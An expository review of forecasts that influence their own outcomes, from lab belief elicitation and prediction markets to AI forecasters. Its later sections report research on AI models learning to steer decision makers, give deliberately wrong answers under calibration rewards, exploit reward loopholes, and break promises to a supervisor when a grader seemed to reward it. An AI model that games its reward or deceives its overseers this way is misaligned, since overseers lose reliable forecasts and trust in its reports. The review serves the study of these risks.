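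An earlier version of the study, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), attributed the false reports to a biased perception of the incentives. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) reached a similar conclusion about a rival method named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. In the usual version, a computer draws a random number. If the number is higher than the subject's report, she gets a lottery with that number as her chance of winning. Otherwise, she wins if the event happens. Sun found that telling subjects about these incentives increased false reports, and attributed this to misunderstanding. Subjects spent the same amount of time on the task with and without the information.

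Comparing the two methods could help settle the matter. Under the rival method, the chance of winning after a report of p is higher by exactly p if the event happens than if it doesn't. Someone who wanted the same chance of winning either way would therefore shade her report towards 0, whereas under the binarized rule she would shade it towards 50%.

More recent work has not removed the concern. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalyse the Pittsburgh data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*. Their reanalysis can test the original calculations but adds no new subjects. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review many experiments in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honesty.

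Mistakes probably account for much of the shading in Pittsburgh, where the only gain from a false report was a more even pair of chances. They are a poor explanation of the Copenhagen results, because players there guaranteed themselves a payment by guessing against their own move and then explained why they did it. People can treat a report as a decision about money, but they do it more competently when the gain is obvious.

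### Events that the forecaster could change

The subjects' reports could not affect the dice, the urns or the other players' moves. The experiments therefore provide evidence about selection by score and about hedging, but not about selection for effects.

The students who estimated their rank came closest to being able to affect the outcome they were predicting, since their own work had helped to determine it. But they had already finished adding when they gave their estimates. If they had given them beforehand, they could still have changed their rank, just as the employee could delay her own project.

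An experimenter could test for steering by making the chance of the red urn depend on the subject's report. The binarized rule doesn't remove the incentive to steer, because the report with the best expected Brier score also has the best chance of winning. Under the restaurant's response function, 0.3 + 0.3(p − 0.3), a subject who honestly reports 0.30 wins 79.0% of the time, and a score-seeker who reports 0.15 wins 79.9%. With an $8 prize, steering is worth about 7 cents, slightly less than the 8 cents that subjects in Pittsburgh gave up by reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8. Subjects who ignored such a small gain might still steer for a larger one.

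With a slope of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the best report is 0 and steering is worth 48 cents. The experimenter would also need a second group for whom the chance of red stays at 0.30 whatever they report. A preference for even chances would raise reports towards 50% in both groups, while steering would lower them only in the first group.

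## Observed forecasts and betting markets that affect events

Outside the laboratory, a forecast can change the event it is about, but nobody knows the event's true probability. Researchers therefore look separately at whether publishing a probability changed what happened (influence) and whether the forecaster chose the number for some reason besides accuracy (motive).

### Election forecasts and turnout

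Simon's work on election forecasts allowed for voters who abandon a candidate because a forecast puts her ahead. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested whether forecasts keep people from voting at all. They had 1,171 members of an online survey panel play a voting game for money.

Each player started with $15 and played five rounds. In each round, a computer put the player on one of two teams, showed a forecast and offered the chance to pay $1 to vote. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. The forecast gave the team's expected vote share and its probability of winning, both of which the experimenters had drawn at random.

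Players voted less often the further the probability of winning was from 50%. A 70% chance lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points compared with a 50% chance (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and a 90% chance lowered it by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). The expected vote share had no detectable effect, though it varied only between 40% and 60%, so a modest effect would have been hard to find.

The players seem to have relied on a rough sense of whether their vote might matter, rather than calculating what it was worth. Winning instead of losing was worth $4, so a $1 vote was worth casting only if it had more than a 1 in 4 chance of deciding the result. Yet in a follow-up, players behaved much the same whether they thought the group had about 32 members or about 512.

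A probability also makes a race look more one-sided than a vote share does. In a survey of 4,151 people, some read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote, and others read the same forecast expressed as an 87% chance of winning. The first group expected her to get 56.5% of the vote, and the second expected 64.6%.

Lower turnout doesn't necessarily change who wins. Suppose 52% of the electorate prefers one candidate, and 60% of each side would normally vote. If turnout falls by 3.4 points on both sides, the candidate still gets 52% of the vote. If it falls only among the candidate's own supporters, that share drops to 50.5%. Players on both sides of the experimental game reacted to lopsided odds, so its results give no reason to expect a drop on only one side. Westwood and colleagues think such a drop may have occurred in 2016, when published forecasts gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99%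 chance and appeared mostly in outlets with liberal audiences. She lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than a percentage point each. Forecasts could therefore have affected the result, but the experiment can't show that they did.

Evidence from real elections mostly concerns information other than forecasts. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories that used to vote after mainland exit polls were released. The study found that this lowered turnout there by 12 percentage points. An exit poll leaves much less doubt about the result than a forecast does, so this is probably close to the largest effect a forecast could have on turnout.

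They also describe an accident on election night in 2018. The website FiveThirtyEight drew bad inferences from partial vote counts, and its live forecast briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. The Republicans' price on PredictIt, a betting market, rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds rose by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. Traders may have been misreading the same partial counts, but the timing suggests that they were reacting to the forecast. It was too late in the evening for the forecast to have influenced many voters. The game shows that forecasts can influence voting, and the accident suggests that they can also influence markets. Neither is evidence that a forecaster intended to have that influence, because the forecasts in the game were random and FiveThirtyEight's was a mistake.

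### Predictions that decide who gets treated

A doctor who withholds treatment because of a forecast can affect the predicted outcome much more directly than a newspaper can affect an election. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy and the treatment was helping these patients.

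Some invented numbers show what happens to the model's accuracy. Suppose the two groups are equally large and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours:

| Policy | Six-month survival, slow-growing | Six-month survival, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 70% | 30% | 0.70 |

The AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It improves here because more of the patients forecast to do badly die.

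The harm would not show up in the Brier score either. A forecast of 0.5 for the fast-growing group scores −0.25 whether or not the patient survives, so the score stays the same when survival drops to 30%. If the hospital then retrains the model, the forecast becomes 0.3 and the expected score improves to −0.21.

A calibration check would show that only 30% of patients with a forecast of 0.5 survived. But it would also flag a model that helped patients. If doctors gave effective drugs to everyone with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients would have one than the model predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple case with two groups of patients, that a model which is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed no outcomes. Either it left treatment as it was, or it changed treatment only where treatment made no difference.

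Their evidence consists of proofs and simulations, and the simulations produced harmful models with improved AUCs even when the treatment effects were of ordinary size. This shows that such influence is possible but doesn't establish how often it occurs. They note that prognostic scores are used in small cell lung cancer to avoid treating patients with a poor outlook, a practice that carries this risk. They suggest that the best test would be to give the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

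The model fits past records and has no motive. The harm comes from the rule that turns its forecasts into treatment decisions. Retraining can entrench that harm. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* warns that a system will learn from the deaths of patients whose treatment was withdrawn, and suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

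From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time and labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. The department wanted its high-risk forecasts to prove wrong, because the label was meant to get students extra help and make them more likely to graduate.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, looked for this effect by comparing students just below the cutoff between labels, who were labeled high-risk, with students just above it, who were labeled moderate-risk. The two groups had almost the same predicted chance of graduating, so any sudden difference in graduation at the cutoff should be due to the label. Comparing overall graduation rates, which were about 97% for low-risk students and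 under 70% for high-risk ones, would not have isolated the label's effect, because the labels were supposed to pick out students who differed.

Among 1,888 students close to the cutoff, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6, so the true effect could be zero. The estimated effect of a moderate-risk label instead of a low-risk one was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

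I don't read this as evidence that the warnings failed. The study was too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a large one of 4.8 points, which is about the gap in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. It also measured only the effect of the label, and only for students near the cutoff.

The schools may have responded only weakly to the scores in any case, which would have limited any effect the forecasts had on outcomes. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department didn't prescribe how schools should act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what they did.

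The scores were consistently too pessimistic, as they would be if the warnings had helped students graduate. But White students with a score of about 0.35 graduated about 80% of the time, and the warnings could explain only a small part of that 45-point gap unless they helped these students far more than those near the cutoff. The Wisconsin study therefore documents an attempt to influence outcomes but doesn't establish that it succeeded. It gives no sign that anyone lowered the scores to get students more help.

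### Overstated chances of rain

Weather forecasts are useful for studying forecasters' motives because the forecast has no effect on the rain. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected 169,163 forecasts for 42 US locations over 14 months. When The Weather Channel, a US broadcaster, gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Under the Brier score, saying 0.2 when the chance is 0.055 adds about 0.021 points to the penalty on average, twice as much as saying 0.8 when the chance is 0.7. Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated.

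Broadcasters may overstate small chances of rain to avoid complaints. Viewers are more likely to complain about getting wet after a dry forecast than about carrying an umbrella they didn't need.

Bickel and Kim found a more mundane explanation in the channel's software. Its meteorologists changed the probability indirectly, by editing a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". A program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that would fit the new words. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry, and the program seems to have treated all dry forecasts as nearly equivalent. The meteorologists' changes made the forecasts more accurate overall but introduced the bias at low probabilities.

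The channel also avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain. Of 16,815 forecasts made eight days ahead, 4,082 gave a 60% chance and only 95 gave 50%. Human forecasters rarely changed forecasts that far ahead, so this pattern came from the computer guidance. In a later paper, *Comparing NWS POP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim attributed the channel's performance to its "forecasting policies and tools". The forecasts are biased, but we can't tell from them alone whether somebody chose those policies to please viewers.

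### Economists who want to be noticed

Economic forecasters have a clearer reason to misreport. Newspapers and newsletters that survey them publicize the most accurate forecaster and seldom mention the least accurate. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) modelled forecasters whose employers pay them partly for accuracy and partly for this publicity, which they share if several are right.

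Suppose 20 forecasters agree that the economy will grow by 2% with probability 0.6, by 1% with probability 0.2 and by 3% with probability 0.2. Those who name the correct figure split $1,000. If all 20 say 2%, each can expect $30, but anyone who switches to 3% can expect $200. Forecasters will keep switching until 12 say 2%, four say 1% and four say 3%, when each can expect $50. Eight of the 20 are then naming a figure they consider unlikely. If their employers paid them for accuracy alone, they would all say 2%.

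These are forecasts of a quantity, but the same problem affects contests where people forecast probabilities, even when the organizers use a strictly proper scoring rule. Suppose ten forecasters each have a credence of 0.7 in rain, and the one with the best Brier score wins $100. If they all report 0.7, they split the prize and get $10 each. If one reports 0.8 instead, that forecaster wins outright whenever it rains, for an expected $70. Reporting 0.6 would win whenever it doesn't rain, for an expected $30. Both reports make the expected Brier score 0.01 worse, but the prize depends on rank, not on the score.

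Asking more questions doesn't solve this. If the other nine give identical honest answers to 100 questions, a forecaster who raises every answer very slightly has a roughly even chance of finishing first, which happens if even slightly more events occur than the others expected. Otherwise the forecaster finishes last, which carries no penalty in a contest that rewards only the winner.

To test their model, Laster and colleagues used 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth that 129 firms gave the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. Banks and industrial corporations, which mostly use forecasts to plan, stayed closest to the average forecast. Independent forecasters, who gain most from being famous, strayed furthest from it. Straying reduced accuracy. Of the 38 firms with long records, only one beat the average forecast over the whole period, and the average forecast's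 typical error was 22% smaller than the average firm's.

The average forecast's greater accuracy is weak evidence of strategy, since averaging also cancels honest mistakes. The difference between industries is better evidence but still indirect, because independent forecasters might use more unusual methods, or people who enjoy disagreeing might be more likely to work for themselves. Overconfidence could also lead forecasters to ignore the average. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* reports that individuals revise their forecasts too much in response to news, including people who don't call themselves professionals. Publicity can hardly explain that habit, so some of what looks like strategy among professionals may be ordinary error.

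Laster and colleagues also cite a 1990 study by Takatoshi Ito, which found that exchange-rate forecasts leaned towards whatever would benefit the forecaster's employer. Ito left open whether this was deliberate or wishful thinking. The growth forecasts that Laster and colleagues studied showed no comparable lean by industry. Their study therefore supports the idea that forecasters wanted publicity, but not that they preferred high or low growth. It did not examine whether the forecasts influenced the economy.

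### Pushing a market price

A prediction market publishes a probability as a price, which traders change by betting. Unlike a decision market, it need not be connected to any choice between actions. Traders can still try to mislead people with their bets, as politicians have done by betting on themselves to make their campaigns look stronger.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how long such a push lasts in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where traders compete for status and for winnings they can donate to charity. In each market they chose at random whether to bet the price up by five percentage points, bet it down by five, or do nothing. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

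Other traders undid part of the change, fairly quickly in the first week and more slowly afterwards. After 60 days, prices were still higher on average where the experimenters had bet "yes" and lower where they had bet "no". Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, more comments or a counterpart on another site. A second experiment, with a currency that traders could exchange for dollars, gave broadly similar results.

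Moving a market price slightly can cost little. On Manifold, a program sells shares from reserves of "yes" and "no" shares. It keeps the product of the two reserves constant and charges more for whichever kind is scarcer. If it starts with 100 of each, a "yes" share that pays $1 costs 50 cents. Raising the price to 55 cents takes $10.55, which buys about 20.1 shares. If the event really has a 50% chance, those shares are worth $10.05 on average, so the trader's expected loss is about 50 cents. Raising the price to 60 cents would bring an expected loss of about $2.06, roughly four times as much for twice the distance. Under the Brier score, doubling the distance between the reported probability and the forecaster's actual belief also quadruples the expected penalty.

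The push can last because later traders don't know who made it. A higher price might mean that somebody has information, so traders can reasonably raise their own estimates a little. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their bets worked partly because a five-point change kept the prices plausible. In an earlier experiment at racetracks, Colin Camerer placed large bets on random horses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and the effect disappeared within about 20 minutes.

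The Manifold experiment shows that bets can influence other people's forecasts, but not that they can influence the events. It provides no evidence about what ordinary traders want, because the experimenters chose their bets at random. Rasooly and Rozzi cite historical attempts to manipulate US election markets in the early twentieth century and a market on the 1999 Berlin state election. The motive in these cases was fairly clear, but nobody knows what the prices would have been without the attempts.

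A manipulated price might eventually affect an election by changing turnout, but the effect would probably be small. If voters behaved like the players in the voting game, moving the published probability from 50% to 55% would lower turnout by less than one percentage point.

### Settling the bet

Someone who controls the event can decide a bet directly, without misleading other traders. In October 2025, people were betting on which words speakers would use during an earnings call at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. At the end of the call, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following the market and read out several of the words, including "Bitcoin" and "staking", which decided the bets on them.

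This is an unusually clear case of influence, because the market's existence prompted him to say the words. It isn't evidence that he wanted to make money or cared which side won. But a speaker who had bought "yes" shares at 20 cents and then said the words would have made 80 cents on each, at no risk.

A forecaster paid by the Brier score also acquires a stake in the event by reporting a probability, but that stake never exceeds one point. A trader can buy a larger stake, up to the amount available on the market. The danger of manipulation is greatest when the event is very easy to bring about, such as the use of a particular word in a speech. It is smaller for an election or a year's economic growth, which no single trader can easily control.

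AI systems are becoming good enough for people to rely on their forecasts in such markets. Professional forecasters beat the AI bots in earlier tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, but the gap has narrowed. Accuracy alone doesn't give these forecasts influence over events, but their influence will grow if many people start acting on them, even if the systems stay the same. Developers could also unintentionally reward exaggeration by running many similar bots and keeping only the one that finishes first, because slightly exaggerated forecasts have an advantage in a contest with a single winner.

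## Training experiments with machine forecasters

Keeping the best of many bots can also reward them for steering events if their predictions affect those events. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this in early experiments on when a system trained to predict learns to make its own task easier.

### A prediction that makes the next one easier

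In the simplest test, a system predicts two random numbers at every step. The loss is the squared error, which rewards reporting the true average just as the Brier score rewards reporting the true probability. Both numbers average 0, so the honest prediction is 0 for each. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step, which makes it perfectly predictable.

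Suppose each of the two numbers normally has a variance of 1. Honest predictions then have an expected loss of 2 per step. A system that keeps predicting just over 0.5 for one number has an expected loss of about 1.25 on that number and none on the other. Like the restaurant's forecaster, this system gives up some accuracy to make the world more predictable.

Ordinary training almost never produced this trick. It moves each prediction towards the number that has just come up, without counting the benefit at the next step, so on average it pulls a prediction of 0.5 back towards 0.

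Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method developers use to tune settings such as the size of each correction. It trains many copies of a system at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and slightly changes the settings. With large populations, the systems often ended up predicting more than 0.5. A copy whose prediction drifts above 0.5 by chance soon has a lower loss, so the procedure copies it.

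The loss and the step-by-step corrections were the same as before. Each system was little more than a pair of adjustable numbers, so it couldn't plan ahead or compare one prediction with another. The predictions were still selected for their effects, but by the copying procedure rather than by the system.

A game gave similar results. In each round, a system either cooperates or defects against its own choice from the previous round. A system that defects gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round, so always cooperating averages 0 and always defecting averages −0.5. The training rewarded only the current round, which favors defecting. Systems learned to defect under ordinary training, but many learned to cooperate when the experimenters added selection between copies. Larger populations and more frequent copying made cooperation more common.

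Krueger and colleagues found that cooperation could also persist without selection between copies. They used Q-learning, which estimates the average reward that follows each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In three of five trials, the system kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It tends to repeat its last choice, so it mostly defects after defecting, which brings low rewards, and mostly cooperates after cooperating, which brings higher ones. Its estimates therefore included some of the later effects of its actions, though nobody had specified that they should.

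Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each system to a different copy of the environment at every step. A system that makes the next prediction easier therefore helps whichever system arrives next instead of itself. Context swapping returned the results of both tests to nearly normal, although cooperation still reached 20% in some cases with ten systems and copying at every step.

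The remedy failed in a more realistic simulation of a news site, where a recommender predicts which article a user will click. The simulation assumes that showing someone an article increases their interest in its topic, and that users who like what they see come back more often, so the audience changes under any recommender. With selection between 20 recommenders, predictions became accurate sooner, but the audience also changed faster, and users' interests moved further from their starting point. This happened only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Among less accurate ones, selection was associated with less change, perhaps because a recommender has to predict users fairly well before it can benefit from changing them.

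### Training through the decision maker's choice

Hudson cites these experiments as evidence that selection can produce steering, and ran others in which the training itself rewards steering. The motivating example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. No forecast for these patients can be correct, because a forecast above 70% leads to care that lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 70% or less leaves the risk at 90%.

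If developers train the forecaster in small steps on what happens to each patient, its forecast will hover around 70%, and under the Brier score about two patients in seven would get the extra care. But the forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%. At that forecast, the unit withholds the extra care and 90% of the patients die, for an expected score of −0.04 − 0.09 = −0.13. Any higher forecast gets the patients treated and has an expected score of −0.41 at best. A forecaster trained to get the best expected score would therefore settle on exactly 70%, and no other forecast would lead to more deaths.

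Hudson's experiment used an artificial problem with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random settings determined the true probability of each outcome after each action. The forecaster, another network, reported outcome probabilities for all eight actions. A simulated principal with randomly generated preferences then chose an action, usually one that looked good given the forecasts.

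The training loss was the negative log score, and Hudson backpropagated through the principal's choice of action. Each update therefore depended partly on how a slightly different forecast would have changed that choice. A stop-gradient removes this dependence.

Forecasts for the actions the principal took became very accurate, more so than under any other method Hudson tried. But average accuracy over all eight actions rose early in training and then fell sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving at about the same point. The forecaster had learned to direct the principal towards actions whose outcomes were easy to predict, much as the publisher's expert did by understating the novel's chances.

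The problem was also self-reinforcing. Once the forecast for an action was badly wrong, the forecaster would score poorly if the principal took that action, so training pushed it to make the action look even worse. Training also discouraged correcting the forecast, because a correction might have led the principal to choose the action.

Hudson compared this with zero-sum scoring, in which each forecaster receives its own score minus a rival's. In one version, the rival is a copy of the forecaster that makes identical forecasts and that training holds fixed. Write D for the probability that the principal takes a given action, s for the forecaster's expected score if it does, and s′ for the copy's. The forecaster's expected payment is the sum over all actions of

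D × (s − s′).

A small change in the forecasts can affect this sum through D or through s. Changing D has no effect on the payment because s and s′ are equal, while changing s changes the payment in proportion to D. Training therefore rewards forecasts for being more accurate but not for influencing the principal. The gradient is nearly the same as if Hudson had stopped it from passing through the principal's choice.

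The other version randomly switched off parts of the same network to produce two slightly different forecasts, then scored them against each other. In both versions, accuracy across all the actions and the principal's results kept improving.

In a further experiment, Hudson started with a forecaster that had already learned to steer. Cutting the path through the principal's choice reduced the steering, and so did scoring the forecaster against an identical copy. Scoring it against a slightly different forecast reduced the steering faster and further. If the principal never takes an action, the forecast for that action can stay wrong because no outcome corrects it. Hudson suggests that a more accurate rival helps because it gains if the principal takes that action.

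Several changes made no major difference, including replacing the log score with the Brier score and first training the forecaster on historical data. The historical training evidently did little to protect against later training that rewarded steering.

These results show that a forecaster will learn to steer if its training directly rewards steering. Hudson deliberately built in the route to steering, as the simplest way to create the problem. The experiment wasn't designed to test whether a forecaster trained only on historical data would start to steer after release, or whether it would learn to search through possible reports on its own.

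### Rewarding a language model for its confidence

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes its own response and receives a reward for it. If the response includes a statement such as "confidence: 0.8", that number is an action in the technical sense, because the model produced it and training makes it more or less likely in future depending on the reward.

Developers usually reward a reasoning model with one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and there is no penalty for claiming to be certain. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added the Brier score to this reward. Their model gives an answer and the probability that the answer is correct. It receives one point for a correct answer or zero for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that probability and the one or zero.

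The extra point for a correct answer also removes an incentive to give wrong answers. Suppose developers used only the Brier score, and the model's best answer had an 80% chance of being right. If the model gave that answer with an honest confidence of 0.8, its expected score would be −0.16. If it gave an answer it knew to be wrong, with a confidence of 0, it would get a perfect score of 0. An answer with a 20% chance of being right, reported with honest confidence, would have the same expected score as the 80% answer.

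The confidence of 0 is honest, because the model has chosen an answer that it can predict will be wrong, like the employee who delayed her project and then correctly forecast that it would be late. Damani and colleagues say this is a risk in earlier work that trained models only for calibration, particularly with larger models.

With the extra point, the model no longer gains by answering wrongly on purpose. The good answer is now worth 0.8 − 0.16 = 0.64, while the deliberately wrong one is still worth 0. An honest forecast of q is worth q², as with the publisher's expert, so the model does best to give its most likely answer and state its true confidence.

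The same fix doesn't work with the log score. If a correct answer earns one point plus the log score, an answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0, so the model does better by giving one whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus lowers this threshold but can't remove it, because the log score puts no limit on the penalty for reporting low confidence in a correct answer. Damani and colleagues prove that a bonus works with any proper rule whose scores are bounded, provided the bonus is large enough.

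They tested the combined reward on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. It trained on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, one or both of which were sometimes missing. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and the proportion of correct answers:

| Reward during training | Accuracy | Brier loss | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
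|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The correctness-only model's figures are what we would expect if it always reported 100% confidence. With 63% of its answers right, its Brier loss and calibration error would then both be 0.37.

Adding the Brier score nearly eliminated the calibration error and barely reduced accuracy. Some of this improvement is easy to achieve, since a model that was right 62% of the time and assigned 62% to every answer would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier loss of about 0.235. The trained model's loss was somewhat lower, at 0.21, so its confidence also carries some information about which answers are right.

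The reward improved calibration more than asking the model to analyse its uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues gave the correctness-only model the same instructions to analyse its confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. It still wasn't fully coherent, because on unfamiliar questions its confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1.

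The model's accuracy shows no sign of deliberate mistakes, which is consistent with the theorem, but it is little evidence of what a model would do without the extra point. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* gives some reason for concern. It describes language models trained by reinforcement learning in four games with built-in loopholes, one of which involved evaluating their own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

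### Confidence in one's own answer and forecasts of events

The deliberately wrong answer is possible because the model controls what it is forecasting. When the question is about an outside event, the risk depends on which responses the training compares. A common method samples several responses to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Damani and colleagues used a version of this method.

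Suppose the question is whether a particular restaurant closed last year. Every response is scored against the same outcome, so the comparison can't reward a response for changing it. If 30% of such restaurants closed, a report of 0.30 scores −0.21 on average and a report of 0.15 scores about −0.23. Training therefore favours the honest report, as a stop-gradient would.

When a model forecasts whether its own answer is right, its choice of answer determines which event it forecasts. A reward based only on the Brier score would therefore favour a nonsensical answer with a confidence of 0 over a good answer with a confidence of 0.8, because the forecast for the nonsensical answer would be perfectly accurate.

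In 2025, Turtel and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to forecasts of real events. If the events in such training are already settled, the model's forecasts can't change them. But if a newspaper trained a model on live forecasts, publishing one per restaurant and comparing scores across restaurants, each score would include the forecast's effect on customers, and the method would again favour 0.15.

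### Does a model want the reward?

Training can reward a behaviour without making a model seek the reward. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI designed a test for reward-seeking (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, meaning whatever process scores its outputs.

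A model that acts to help users and one that acts to get high marks from its grader will behave alike as long as the grader rewards helping users. To tell them apart, the researchers give two copies of a model opposite beliefs by training them on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy learns that graders reward one style of code while users prefer another, and the other learns the reverse. Both copies then write code. If each tends to use the style it was taught that graders reward, the model is acting to get high marks rather than to help users.

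Telling the model what the grader rewards would be less reliable, because models can recognize a test. In one case, a model's output stated that the model should side with users because graders would reward that.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. Their preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

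An experiment on honesty gave the clearest numbers. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the opposite of whatever the grader rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, gives these rates of broken promises:

| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
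|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it thought the grader rewarded honesty, so it would have seemed trustworthy from those results alone. The difference between the columns is better evidence than either rate alone, because reading documents about honesty may make a model more honest regardless of what they say about graders.

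To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to favour users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the test correctly identified which group each model favoured. They also tried the test on a model that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained to cheat for rewards. That model's gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

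The growth in reward-seeking may not be typical of reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous writer vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways to tell why, and one failed replication doesn't undermine the o3 measurements.

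The test also can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further training. Applied to the restaurant forecasters, it couldn't distinguish the score-seeker from a rival who wants a good score because she thinks it will keep her in the job.

### Why reward-seeking might spread

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework separately measures each training pressure that raises or lowers a trait's frequency.

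Some invented numbers show how selection by reward can work. Suppose 20% of a model's responses involve thinking about the grader. They earn full reward 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If training makes each kind of response more common in proportion to its average reward, the share of grader-focused responses becomes

0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.23.

After 20 such rounds, it is about 91%.

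The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, describes this process in general. It divides the change in a trait's average into a part due to selection, which depends on the trait's correlation with reward, and a part due to changes in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on patterns of activity inside a language model. The experimenters trained the model on mathematics problems for 20 steps and adjusted only the parts of the network that come after the patterns, so any change in how often a pattern appeared had to come from selection. Although the reward depended only on correct answers, the equation accurately described how the patterns' frequencies changed. A pattern's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became more or less common.

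Van der Weij and colleagues predict that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. If the 20 rounds in the invented example are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has an advantage in two rounds, so its share rises from 20% to about 26%. Thinking about the grader helps in all 20 rounds and still reaches 91%. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

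Neither the framework nor the o3 experiment shows that a pure predictor would become a score-seeker. The o3 versions learned from rewards for their own outputs, and the tests involved code and broken promises, not forecasts. A predictor that only learns to match historical records doesn't have its outputs reinforced this way.

Even if developers use reinforcement learning, forecasting questions that are already settled give score-seeking no direct advantage, because an honest forecaster would give the same answers. Score-seeking could still spread if the responses that showed it happened to be more accurate for another reason, such as more careful reasoning. It could also spread if developers mixed forecasting questions with many other kinds of task, because a model might learn to seek reward on those tasks and then do the same when forecasting.

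Researchers could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method to test this by training one copy of a forecaster on documents stating that nobody reacts to its forecasts, and another on documents stating that readers react strongly. If the correct forecast were the same in both cases, an honest forecaster would report it in both, while a score-seeker that believed the documents would move its report away from the correct forecast in the second.
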